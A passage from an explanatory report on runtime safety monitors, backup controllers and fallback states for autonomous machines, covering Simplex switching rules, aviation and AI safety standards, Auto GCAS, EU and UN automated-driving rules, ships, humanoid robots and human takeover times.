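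Some researchers let the two controllers share information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary switches. The paper extends this cooperation to perception, the part of the system that interprets sensor data. Sharing information could make the machine more useful, but each added connection could also let one fault affect both sides, so it needs the same scrutiny as any other shared part.

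### When to switch

The monitor must switch while the backup can still keep the system in the safe set. The safe set, S, contains every state in which the machine is doing no harm, where a "state" includes its speed as well as its position. The recoverable region, R, is the part of S from which the backup can keep the machine inside S from then on. The main controller may stay in charge only if:

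every state the machine could reach before the next check is in R

A monitor that only watches for the edge of S can switch controllers too late. A robot one metre from a wall is still in S because it has not hit anything, but if it is moving towards the wall at 2 m/s and needs more than a metre to stop, it is already outside R and no controller can prevent the collision. Rueß and Burton give a similar condition for automatic emergency braking, EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that braking from any state in the safe set must leave the car in that set.

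For a robot that only has to stop in front of obstacles, R comes from a short calculation. If v is its speed, t the total delay before the brakes take effect (including the time between checks) and a its braking rate, the distance it needs is:

stopping distance = v × t + v²/(2a)

At 2 m/s, with a 0.3-second delay and braking at 1 m/s², the robot travels 0.6 m before it starts to slow down and another 2 m while braking. The monitor must therefore switch while an obstacle is still at least 2.6 m away.

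Most machines are harder to analyse, because they turn, tilt or carry shifting loads. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) sorts the methods for setting the switching rule into three groups. Engineers can approximate the region in advance with a fixed set of states. They can derive formulas, like the one above, that the machine evaluates quickly while running. Or the machine can calculate while running whether the backup could recover from the current state, and fall back on a stored safe manoeuvre if the calculation takes too long. The choice trades computing time against caution. A rough approximation has to be smaller than the true region to be safe, so the backup will sometimes take over when the main controller could have carried on.

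### A wet floor

The calculation above assumes that the brakes slow the robot at 1 m/s². If someone has just mopped the floor and the braking rate is halved, the robot needs 4.6 m:

| Floor and speed | During the delay | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 2 m/s | 0.6 m | 2.0 m | 2.6 m |
| Wet, 2 m/s | 0.6 m | 4.0 m | 4.6 m |
| Wet, 1.4 m/s | 0.4 m | 2.0 m | 2.4 m |

The monitor still switches at 2.6 m, and the backup brakes as hard as it can. The robot hits the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s, with half its original kinetic energy. Every part has worked as designed, but the engineers calculated R for a dry floor. Simplex assumes that engineers can determine at design time the states from which the backup can take over. Törngren and colleagues call this a "closed world assumption" and identify it as a general limit of Simplex. An unforeseen condition can therefore defeat the monitor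 as well as the main controller.

The designer could reduce the problem in three ways. The monitor could always assume a wet floor and switch at 4.6 m, but then the robot would keep stopping for people who were in no danger. The robot could brake fully for a moment at the start of each corridor and measure how quickly it slows, which would detect most slippery floors but not a puddle halfway along. Or the designer could keep the switching distance at 2.6 m and cap the speed at 1.4 m/s, so that the robot stops in time on either floor. The cap makes journeys take up to 43 per cent longer, but it also protects against other causes of weak braking, such as a heavy load or worn pads, as long as the robot can still brake at least half as hard as normal.

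### Standards for aircraft and for AI

The international standards body ASTM has an aviation standard for this kind of design, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269 and written mainly for drones. Under this method, which the standard calls run-time assurance, an aircraft may use a function that its developer can't certify in the usual way, such as a neural network or a part from the car industry, if certified components keep the function's behaviour within bounds.

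Its parts match those of Simplex, except that it adds an input manager, which checks outside data before the monitor or the backup uses it, for example by comparing independent measurements. If a drone's position readings show that it moved 50 m in one second but its airspeed sensor shows 10 m/s in light wind, one of them is wrong. Without this check, one bad sensor could cause errors in the monitor, which is supposed to catch the main controller's mistakes.

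ASTM also distinguishes the predefined bound, which the aircraft must not cross, from the trigger threshold, the earlier point at which the monitor switches. For the robot on a dry floor, the bound is contact with the obstacle and the threshold is 2.6 m. Crossing the threshold is a normal event, but the protection has failed if the system crosses the bound.

Nagarajan and colleagues, members of the working group for the second edition, require every condition in which the main function will operate to be covered by a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Designers must fill any gap in this coverage or forbid flight in those conditions. If a drone's monitor relies on a camera that works only in daylight, the drone must not fly at night, even if its main controller works well in the dark. Nagarajan and colleagues also require the protective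 components to meet the level of assurance that the main function would otherwise have needed, so the developer can make the backup simple but can't save money by holding it to a lower standard.

ASTM lists faster updates among the benefits, since the developer can improve the main function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. This is attractive for learned software, which changes often, but an update can also cause more accidents by making the system need its backup more often. Suppose the backup fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and a new version of the main controller needs it ten times as often as the old one. The accident rate from this cause rises tenfold, even though the backup is as reliable as before. An operator should therefore track how often the backup takes over and treat an increase as a reason to withdraw an update.

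For AI in other kinds of equipment, the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers two related patterns. In one, a detection mechanism switches control away from the AI. In the other, a supervision function keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. For example, a supervisor could reduce any speed command above 1.4 m/s to 1.4 m/s and leave the AI's other commands unchanged. This avoids an abrupt change of controller, but it suits only dangers that a designer can express as a limit on commands. The report also covers safety functions without AI that protect AI-controlled equipment, as in the robot example.

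A technical report sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. ISO/IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The comment period on a draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026.

### Evidence from fighter aircraft

The best field evidence for automatic takeover comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on its F-16 fighters in 2014. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. Between 1992 and 2004, the Air Force lost 34 F-16s and 24 lives this way, according to DefenceTalk.

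Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS* describes a system the company developed with the Air Force and NASA. The system compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, at the last instant that still allows a recovery, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. In one case, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system began the recovery as he regained consciousness.

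This is the Simplex rule with a human pilot in place of the main controller. ASTM uses ground-collision avoidance as the first worked example in its standard. By the company's count, the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reported that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would install the system. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will also fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

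Each save is fairly convincing, since an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot has few other ways to survive. But a count of saves leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. This figure describes the system's capability, not a measured change in the accident rate. Measuring that change would require crashes per flight hour on similar missions before and after the system was introduced.

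*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks avoiding unnecessary activations, known as nuisance fly-ups, above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense because annoyed pilots may switch the system off. For example, if a system could prevent 98 per cent of crashes but a fifth of pilots turned it off, it would prevent only about 78 per cent overall. A system that could prevent 90 per cent and that every pilot left on would be better.

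A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, counted three nuisance fly-ups in 1,000 flight hours in his squadron. At that rate, 600 aircraft each flying 200 hours a year would have 360 nuisance fly-ups a year, compared with roughly one recorded save. Because the pilot counted only three events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 per 1,000 hours, and one squadron may not be typical. Pilots also complained about fly-ups during strafing, when they deliberately dive towards the ground.

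Pilots may tolerate such a ratio because a brief climb usually does little harm. Testers also found that more protection didn't always mean more nuisance activations. According to Edwards Air Force Base, adjustments since 2010 to the predicted flight paths, automatic recoveries and altitude buffers were meant to widen protection and make nuisances less likely. More accurate prediction lets the system wait longer before it acts.

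Auto GCAS has an easier task than a monitor for a driverless car. The ground stays still and is already mapped, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. On a road, obstacles move, the monitor has to detect them with its own sensors, and a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. Auto GCAS's record in fighters shows that automatic takeover can work well when engineers can calculate the recoverable region accurately, but it is much weaker evidence that takeover would work well on roads.

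### A backup that may be perfect

Two safeguards rarely fail independently, as the earlier example of two channels in heavy rain showed, so engineers can't simply multiply their failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which a similar multiplication is valid, but it requires one channel to be so simple that it might have no dangerous design flaws.

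The idea came out of the difficulty of assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. Nobody could credibly call it flawless, but the secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that it is reasonable to ask how likely it is to be flawless.

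Let p<sub>A</sub> be the chance that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and p<sub>B</sub> the chance that the simple channel has any dangerous design flaw. The system fails only if both channels fail, and the simple channel can fail only if it has a flaw (leaving aside hardware failures, which Littlewood and Rushby ignore for simplicity). Therefore:

chance that both fail ≤ chance that A fails and B has a flaw = p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>

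The multiplication is valid because whether B has a flaw doesn't depend on the demand, even though a difficult demand makes A more likely to fail. The result is an upper bound because it assumes that a flawed B fails every time A does. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

In the rain example, each channel failed once in 100 emergencies and both failed together once in 1,000. If the second channel instead had a 1 per cent chance of containing any flaw, the chance of both failing together would be at most 1 in 10,000. Rain would not change this bound, because a flawless channel also works in the rain.

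This result lets a developer justify confidence that a channel is flawless instead of showing by testing that it rarely fails. Showing by testing that a channel fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. Confidence that it is flawless can come from a precise specification, a mathematical proof that the design meets it and a clean test record, which are all feasible only for a simple channel. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel.

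However, nobody knows p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> exactly, and doubts about the two can be connected. If the engineers misunderstood the hazard, both channels may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a shared mistake, and that both channels would then fail on every demand. The overall probability of failure rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the shared mistake. For example, a proof that the robot's braking routine stops it within 2.6 m does not hold on a wet floor.

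Sensors can undermine the argument too. Littlewood and Rushby mention an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008. The aircraft's flight controls used different versions of critical software, but a single algorithm filtered false spikes from the data on the wing's angle to the airflow, and it filtered them badly. The problem is harder for a driverless car's backup. If the backup needs a neural network to find pedestrians, it is too complex for anyone to believe it is flawless. A bumper switch or a short-range distance sensor could more plausibly be flawless, but it detects less and detects it later.

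### Keeping protection apart from normal control

A backup is of little use if the main controller can overrule it. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, is a useful example because its beams and magnets store enough energy to wreck the equipment around them. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes two separate systems in ATLAS, one of the LHC's large experiments. The control system brings the detector into the states it needs for collecting data. The Detector Safety System, which has its own redundancy, can override normal operation and shut equipment down when it detects a dangerous condition.

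Control and protection are different jobs that can conflict. The control system is meant to keep the experiment running, and its operators often change settings to get better data. If one program did both jobs, a change meant to avoid an interruption could weaken the protection without anyone noticing. Engineers at a delivery company face the same pressure when they want fewer unexplained stops. So a robot's monitor needs its own sensors and power supply, and the robot's main software must not have permission to change the switching distance or turn the monitor off.

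Sakharov also argues that good protection lets a machine do more, because operators can explore more demanding conditions when they trust the protection. The commercial case for a backup controller is the same, since a robot with a trustworthy backup can use a main controller that nobody could otherwise approve.

Separation does not correct a wrong estimate of the danger. On 19 September 2008, during tests of the LHC's magnets, an electrical fault caused an arc that damaged the machine and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The helium flowed out much faster than in the worst credible case of an earlier risk analysis. Engineers then reassessed that case and changed the protection. The robot's designers would similarly have to recalculate its switching distance after its first collision on a wet floor.

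## Choosing a fallback state and reaching it

A backup controller needs a fallback state to bring the machine to. A warehouse robot can usually brake and stand still, because the floor supports it, no traffic is coming from behind, and staff can reach it within minutes. Few other machines meet all three conditions, and even a warehouse robot can stop in the wrong place.

| Machine | Obvious fallback state | Where it makes things worse |
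|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Brake and stand still | In front of a fire exit |
| Car | Stop in its lane | On a level crossing, or in rising water |
| Multirotor drone | Land where it is | Over a lake or a crowd |
| Ship | Stop the engine | In a narrow channel with a current |
| Humanoid robot | Cut the power | Next to a person, because it falls over |

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to include a landing. Since no single state is safe everywhere, designers have to provide several and a way to choose between them.

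### Four states and the moves between them

Hawkins and colleagues start with a simple model. A system is either inside or outside its operating domain, and it is either operating autonomously or not, which gives four states:

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Operating autonomously** | State 1: normal running | State 2: higher risk |
| **Not operating autonomously** | State 3 | State 4 |

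There are twelve possible moves between these states, and developers have to work out how each could become unsafe. One example is a ship that can navigate itself only where the channel is wide enough. If the channel narrows and the ship keeps control, it has moved from state 1 to state 2. If it gives up control while the channel is still wide, it moves to state 3, which is dangerous if the crew aren't ready. The ship may also be able to avoid the problem by choosing a route with wider channels.

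The system can leave state 2 in three ways: return to its domain under its own control, return with autonomy switched off, or switch off autonomy where it is. Hawkins and colleagues say the last "should be safe" because it ends autonomous operation outside the domain. For an empty robotaxi or a drone, that is true only if the machine is harmless when nothing is controlling it. A car that pulls over in a flood also stays in state 2 until it has stopped, so its fallback has to work in conditions the rest of the system was not designed for.

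They then require a "minimum risk strategy" for operation outside the domain. Often the best strategy is to return to the domain. A robotic submarine that sinks below its permitted depth should rise again. A car caught in extreme weather can't change the weather, so it needs another strategy. The strategy may be a set of behaviours instead of a single action, as with the "safe modes" of spacecraft. A satellite that loses power or orientation while out of contact turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the ground and listens for commands.

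Safe modes suit satellites because a satellite can usually wait for hours without endangering anyone. A robotic submarine in a similar mode must also keep clear of ships, and a car has passengers and other road users to protect. Hawkins and colleagues point out that automotive engineers decide which of these risks are acceptable, while the people in and around the car bear them, and ask developers to document and communicate the basis for that decision.

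### Ranking the candidates

One way to turn such a strategy into a design takes four steps:

1. List the states the machine could end up in.
2. For each one, write down what must still work for the machine to get there.
3. While the machine is running, remove the states it can no longer reach and rank the rest by their risk at the current place and time.
4. Keep a last resort that needs almost nothing.

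For a driverless car on a motorway, the first two steps might produce this list:

| Candidate | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Drive slowly to a depot | Nearly everything | A long journey with a fault |
| Take the next exit and park | All-round sensing, map, steering, brakes | Several more minutes in traffic |
| Pull onto the hard shoulder | Sensing ahead and to one side, steering, brakes | Changing lanes with poor vision |
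| Stop in the lane | Sensing ahead, steering, brakes | Another vehicle hits it from behind |
| Brake without steering | Brakes with their own energy supply | The car leaves its lane on a bend |

The last row is a poor outcome almost everywhere, but it remains available when the computer, cameras and main power supply have all failed. For a robotic submarine, the equivalent is a weight held by an electromagnet. If the power fails, the weight drops and the vehicle floats up.

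Reaching a fallback state is easy to get wrong, because the state can depend on a part that somebody has switched off. In June 1998 the solar observatory SOHO entered its emergency mode, in which it was supposed to keep facing the sun. The mode needed a gyroscope that an error in a modified command sequence had left switched off, according to the investigation board of NASA and the European Space Agency. The ground team then misread the situation and switched off a second gyroscope, which was working. SOHO spun out of control, and engineers needed three months to return it to normal operation. Regularly checking that each fallback state was still reachable might have revealed the first error before SOHO needed the emergency mode.

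The machine should also rank the fallback states before anything fails, since the fault may disable the computer that ranks them. While the main controller is working, it can send the backup a new plan, for example ten times a second. At 90 km/h a car travels only 2.5 m between updates, so the last plan is nearly current when the main controller fails. But other vehicles keep moving during the several seconds it takes to stop, so the backup needs some forward sensing of its own to respond to them. The plan also contains any mistake the main controller had already made, such as choosing to stop on a hard shoulder that is marked on its map but doesn't exist.

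### How far a car travels while stopping

European rules for driverless vehicles aim to keep braking at or below 4 metres per second squared during a fallback stop. A car braking at a steady rate a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2a) and a time of v/a. At 4 m/s², a car travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s) takes 6.25 seconds and about 78 m to stop. Braking twice as hard halves both the time and the distance.

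| Speed | Time at 4 m/s² | Distance at 4 m/s² | Distance at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.1 s | 9 m | 4 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 24 m | 12 m |
| 90 km/h | 6.25 s | 78 m | 39 m |
| 130 km/h | 9.0 s | 163 m | 81 m |

Gentle braking protects people in the vehicles behind. Suppose an automated car and the car 25 m behind it are both travelling at 90 km/h, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². That driver needs about 90 m to stop. If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², the driver has 103 m and stops in time, but if it brakes at 8 m/s², the driver has only 64 m and hits it.

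The drawback is that the car stops well beyond the point where it starts to brake, so it has to choose the stopping place first. A 5 m long car approaching a 15 m wide level crossing at 50 km/h needs 24 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². If it starts braking when its front is between 24 m and 4 m from the crossing, it will stop with some part of it on the crossing. At 50 km/h, the car covers that stretch in about 1.4 seconds, before it reaches the tracks.

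A car that brakes as soon as it detects a fault will therefore sometimes stop on a railway crossing, where a train could hit it. If the car is more than about 12 m from the crossing, it can avoid this by braking at 8 m/s². If it is closer, it should wait until it is 4 m away, a delay of at most 0.6 seconds, and then brake gently so that it stops just past the crossing. This assumes the road beyond is clear. The safest rule is the one human drivers learn, which is not to enter a crossing without room to leave it.

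### Stop here, or drive on?

Reaching a better stopping place usually means driving further with a fault. Flex 1888, a guide from Britain's national standards body, BSI, considers the risk of the manoeuvre together with the risk at the place where the vehicle stops, and looks for the combination with the lowest total. It describes the fallback's trigger as "key" to that choice.

The arithmetic shows why. Counting every crash as equally bad:

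expected crashes = (seconds moving × crash rate while moving) + (seconds stopped × crash rate while stopped)

Suppose a car travelling at 90 km/h can stop in its lane immediately, stop on the hard shoulder 500 m ahead, or stop in a car park 5 km ahead. If it holds its speed and then brakes at 4 m/s², it takes about 6, 23 or 203 seconds to stop. Help takes 20 minutes to arrive. The crash rates in this example are invented. While stopped, the car is hit 5 times per million seconds in the lane, 0.2 times on the shoulder and never in the car park. While moving, it crashes 10 times per million seconds with a minor fault, 100 times with a serious one and 1,000 times when it is nearly blind.

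| Crashes per 10,000 fallbacks | Minor fault | Serious fault | Nearly blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane at once | 61 | 66 | 123 |
| Hard shoulder, 500 m ahead | 5 | 26 | 234 |
| Car park, 5 km ahead | 20 | 203 | 2,031 |

The shoulder is the best place to stop for the first two faults, and the lane is best for a car that can barely detect its surroundings. On these figures, the car should drive to the shoulder unless it would crash more often than about once every 49 minutes of driving. The car park is not the best choice for any of the faults, although it is the safest place to be stopped.

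Nobody will know the real rates this precisely, especially when a car's sensor is damaged, but the options differ enough that rough figures would often give the same answer. The risk also depends heavily on how long the car waits for help. If help takes an hour, the figure for stopping in the lane with a minor fault rises from 61 to 181, so a faster recovery service can reduce the risk without any change to the car.

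### What EU law requires

The main EU rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles that run in a set area, run between fixed points or park themselves. Under the regulation, a minimal risk manoeuvre aims at "minimising risks in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition", and a minimal risk condition is a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash".

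The vehicle must perform the manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary of its operating domain or when a failure prevents it from doing the whole driving task. Lesser faults don't require a stop, and the vehicle may respond with a temporary restriction such as a lower speed. Passengers must have a way to request the manoeuvre.

During the manoeuvre, the vehicle must:

- slow to a standstill "in the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road;
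- aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², although it may brake harder after a severe failure;
- allow for any loss of steering or braking;
- signal what it is doing to passengers and other road users, for example with hazard lights.

A separate limit applies to buses and other vehicles intended to carry standing or unrestrained passengers. Where no specific traffic rule applies, they must normally keep total horizontal acceleration to at most 2.4 m/s². Braking at that rate, a shuttle travelling at 50 km/h needs 40 m to stop instead of 24 m. The Commission accepts that exceeding the limit may be appropriate in an emergency, so the designer has to weigh the risk of a passenger falling against the risk of stopping in a worse place.

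The vehicle may leave the condition only after its self-checks, an operator on board, a remote operator or some combination of these confirm that the cause has gone. Self-checks alone can therefore be enough, which seems reasonable when a muddy sensor has been cleaned. They are weaker evidence when the cause was a wrong design assumption, as it probably was in the San Antonio flood, because every component would pass its test. An operator on board can also request that a stopped vehicle move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, and a remote operator can do the same if it is safe. This reduces the drawback of stopping quickly in a poor place.

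The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), incorporated in the consolidated version dated 24 March 2026, leaves both definitions and the requirements above unchanged but adds rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. Such a car must go straight to the minimal risk condition if it detects misuse or damage to itself. It may continue if it appears to have left its domain, for example because of a brief positioning error, but then confirms that it is still inside. It may leave the minimal risk condition when a driver takes over manually. At 30 km/h the car can stop within 9 m, so these simpler rules carry less risk than they would on a motorway.

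### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

In June 2026 the vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. They fall under different treaties and take effect in different ways.

Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the new rules were expected to enter into force in roughly a month. But Regulation 185 is still a draft in the United Nations (2026) treaty notice, dated 30 July. It will become binding six months after that, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. Global Technical Regulation 26 doesn't bind drivers or manufacturers directly. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment*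 (2026) explains, each member of the second treaty is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation into national law, and may conclude that it can't.

Both use the term "mitigated risk condition", where EU law uses "minimal risk condition". In May 2026, drafters were still replacing "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a table of the global regulation, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). The same amendment set a braking figure of 4 m/s² in that table.

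The new word was most likely chosen because "minimal" overstated how safe the state is. A car stopped in a motorway lane is safer than one driving without working sensors, but its risk is far from minimal. The EU definition already requires only a state that "reduces" risk. BSI had made a similar correction years earlier. In January 2020 it defined a minimal risk condition as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", and by June as a stopped condition that a vehicle reaches "in order to reduce" the risk.

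The weaker word describes the state more accurately, but it also makes a poor stopping place easier to defend. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposed distinguishing between attainable and expected conditions. The attainable condition is the best one the vehicle can reach given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected condition is the best one it could reach if the limits of the driving system were ignored. If the road has an empty hard shoulder but the software can't change lanes, the attainable condition is a stop in the lane and the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. A regulator who judges only by the attainable condition holds less capable systems to a lower standard.

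The UN rules leave most of the choice to the manufacturer. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, in a proposed passage, states that the requirements cover when a vehicle must reach the fallback state, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. It could, for example, stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space. This fits the approach of both regulations, which rely more on the manufacturer's safety management and its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) than on pass-or-fail tests.

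### When a car stops in a bad place

The UN rules require manufacturers to report certain events, including a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. Suppose a car develops a fault, stops just beyond a blind bend, applies its parking brake and switches on its hazard lights. A lorry swerves and narrowly misses it. Because the car did stop, it's unclear whether the manufacturer would have to report this as a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition.

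In April 2026, SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, objected to draft guidance that went further than the regulation. In *ADS* (2026), a proposal to change that guidance, SAE argued that the regulation doesn't define an "unsafe stop location". It also argued that the regulation doesn't require a report when a vehicle reaches the condition in such a place, or when conflicts occur while it is there. SAE didn't ask for these gaps to be closed. On the same day, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed wording under which every automated driving feature must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving its domain. SAE therefore accepted the aim but opposed a duty to report on it.

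The working group's July revision, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, largely gives SAE what it wanted for now. It drops the provisions on the choice of stopping place and adds a different example of failure, in which the system doesn't reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. This is close to Stanford's attainable condition. If the safety case allows for stopping in the lane, the car beyond the blind bend would not count as a failure under this example.

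The group postponed the harder question of what to do when the stopping place may have contributed to a collision before the vehicle moved on. The group will address it in a second phase of work, which starts with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026. Draft amendments are due by January 2029. Britain has submitted open questions about how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what a manufacturer must do afterwards. Canada wants the guidance to state that the system must select a condition as well as try to reach it. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

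SAE has a point that manufacturers can't report consistently on a term nobody has defined. But regulators could collect facts that don't require a judgement about safety: whether the vehicle stopped in a lane, on a shoulder or off the road, how long it stayed there, and whether anything hit it. EU law already requires the vehicle to record the time, position and reason when it begins the manoeuvre and when it reaches the condition. Sending those records to the regulator for every fallback would show which fleets regularly stop in bad places, including fleets that haven't yet had a crash as a result.

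### Ships

Stopping takes longer at sea and is less useful. Under the International Maritime Organization (IMO) manoeuvring standards, a ship ordered full astern from its test speed should generally stop within 15 ship lengths, or 3 km for a 200 m ship. It needs water flowing past its rudder to steer, so it loses steering as it slows. Once stopped, it drifts, and a one-knot current across a channel would carry it 100 m in just over three minutes.

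A ship therefore needs fallback states that involve movement or active control:

| Fallback state | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Continue slowly on a safe heading | Engine, rudder, position, a lookout for traffic | In a channel that bends or ends |
| Hold position with thrusters | Power, thrusters, position | In strong wind or current |
| Anchor | A working anchor release, suitable depth and seabed | In deep water or over cables |
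| Drift and warn other ships | Lights and a radio on battery power | Near rocks or in heavy traffic |

The IMO's code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (the MASS Code) allows for this variety. Its drafts define a fallback state as one designed for a ship that can't remain within its operational envelope, the maritime counterpart of an operating domain. Unlike the road rules, this definition doesn't require the vessel to stop. The IMO's timetable called for a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one taking effect on 1 January 2032, after a period of experience with the voluntary version.

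The wider definition suits ships but is harder for an assessor to check. A ship moving slowly on a safe heading looks much like one that has not entered a fallback state, whereas it is easy to see that a car has stopped. The assessor needs to know how long the state remains safe. If the ship has 6 km of open water ahead and moves at 5 knots, there are about 39 minutes for someone to take control or for the ship to move to another state, such as anchoring.

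### Robots that have to balance

IEC 60204-1, the electrical standard for machinery, distinguishes three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 stops the machine but leaves the power on. Industrial machines usually have an emergency stop, which must be category 0 or 1 and so ends with the power off. This works well for a robot arm bolted to the floor, as long as brakes hold the arm up.

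A humanoid robot without power falls over. If it topples like a rigid rod of length L, its head hits the ground at a speed of √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.7 m tall, that is about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h, which is faster than an object dropped from the same height would land. A real robot has joints that fold, so it would probably hit less hard, but it could still seriously injure a child or someone kneeling beside it.

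The robot can use the same kind of ranked list as the car. If its balance is sound, it can stand still under power. It can also squat or sit down and then switch off, which is a category 1 stop. If a leg fails, it may manage only to fall in a chosen direction with its joints relaxed. The last resort is to cut the power. Unlike the submarine's falling weight, this requires almost nothing of the robot but needs a clear floor for 1.7 m in every direction.

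Sitting down also takes time. If it takes 2 seconds and a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the person covers 3.2 m before the robot is down. The robot could reach 1.7 m if it fell, so it would have to start sitting when the person is still 4.9 m away. In a busy warehouse, the robot would spend much of the day sitting, so its operator may do better to keep people out of its area with a fence and an interlocked gate.

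ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, whether on legs, wheels or anything else. It is still a draft, so a manufacturer can't yet claim to meet it. In the meantime, a buyer can ask to see what the robot does when someone presses the emergency stop while it is carrying a load down a ramp.

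## Human takeover, remote help and fleet-wide failures

Fallback states often depend on people. A ship holding a safe heading still needs its crew, and a robotaxi stopped on the hard shoulder needs a recovery team. Many designs also rely on someone to take over or give advice before the machine has to stop. That person is a safeguard only if they notice the problem, understand it, and have the means and time to act. A ship's crew in open water may have half an hour or more, while a driver on a motorway may have only a few seconds.

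### How long a driver needs

Hawkins and colleagues cite a figure of about 35 seconds for a driver to stabilise the steering after taking over from an autonomous car. At 90 km/h, the car travels 875 m in that time. The figure matches a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds. They switched the automation off either at regular intervals or when drivers had been looking away from the road, and steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle in both cases.

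Other studies give much shorter times because they measure when the driver takes control, not when the driving becomes steady. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at about 113 km/h, with no emergency. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies.

| What the researchers measured | Time | Distance at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to take over, 129 studies | 2.7 s | 68 m |
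| Median driver who had been reading (Eriksson and Stanton) | 6.1 s | 152 m |
| Slowest driver in the same experiment | 25.7 s | 643 m |
| Time until steering is steady | 35 s | 875 m |

The driver has some control for at least part of the 875 m. Slightly unsteady steering is probably harmless on a straight, empty road, but not in a narrow lane through roadworks. The short average times are also less reassuring than they look, because many of the experiments staged emergencies that required quick action. When Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they reached an obstacle, those with less warning acted sooner but generally drove worse. Volunteers in a simulator also expect something to happen, unlike someone whose car has driven itself without trouble for months.

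Designers have to allow for slow drivers as well as typical ones. A car braking gently at 4 m/s² stops from 90 km/h in 6.25 seconds, about as long as the median driver who had been reading needed to take control. So the car shouldn't depend on the driver to avoid harm. The UN regulation on motorway lane-keeping gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins to stop by itself. A prompt response avoids an awkward stop, but safety depends on the car's own fallback.

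### Attention, skill and the ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate. The operator has to watch a process that rarely goes wrong, although research since the 1940s had found that people can't watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour. When something does go wrong, the operator needs more skill than usual and has had less practice.

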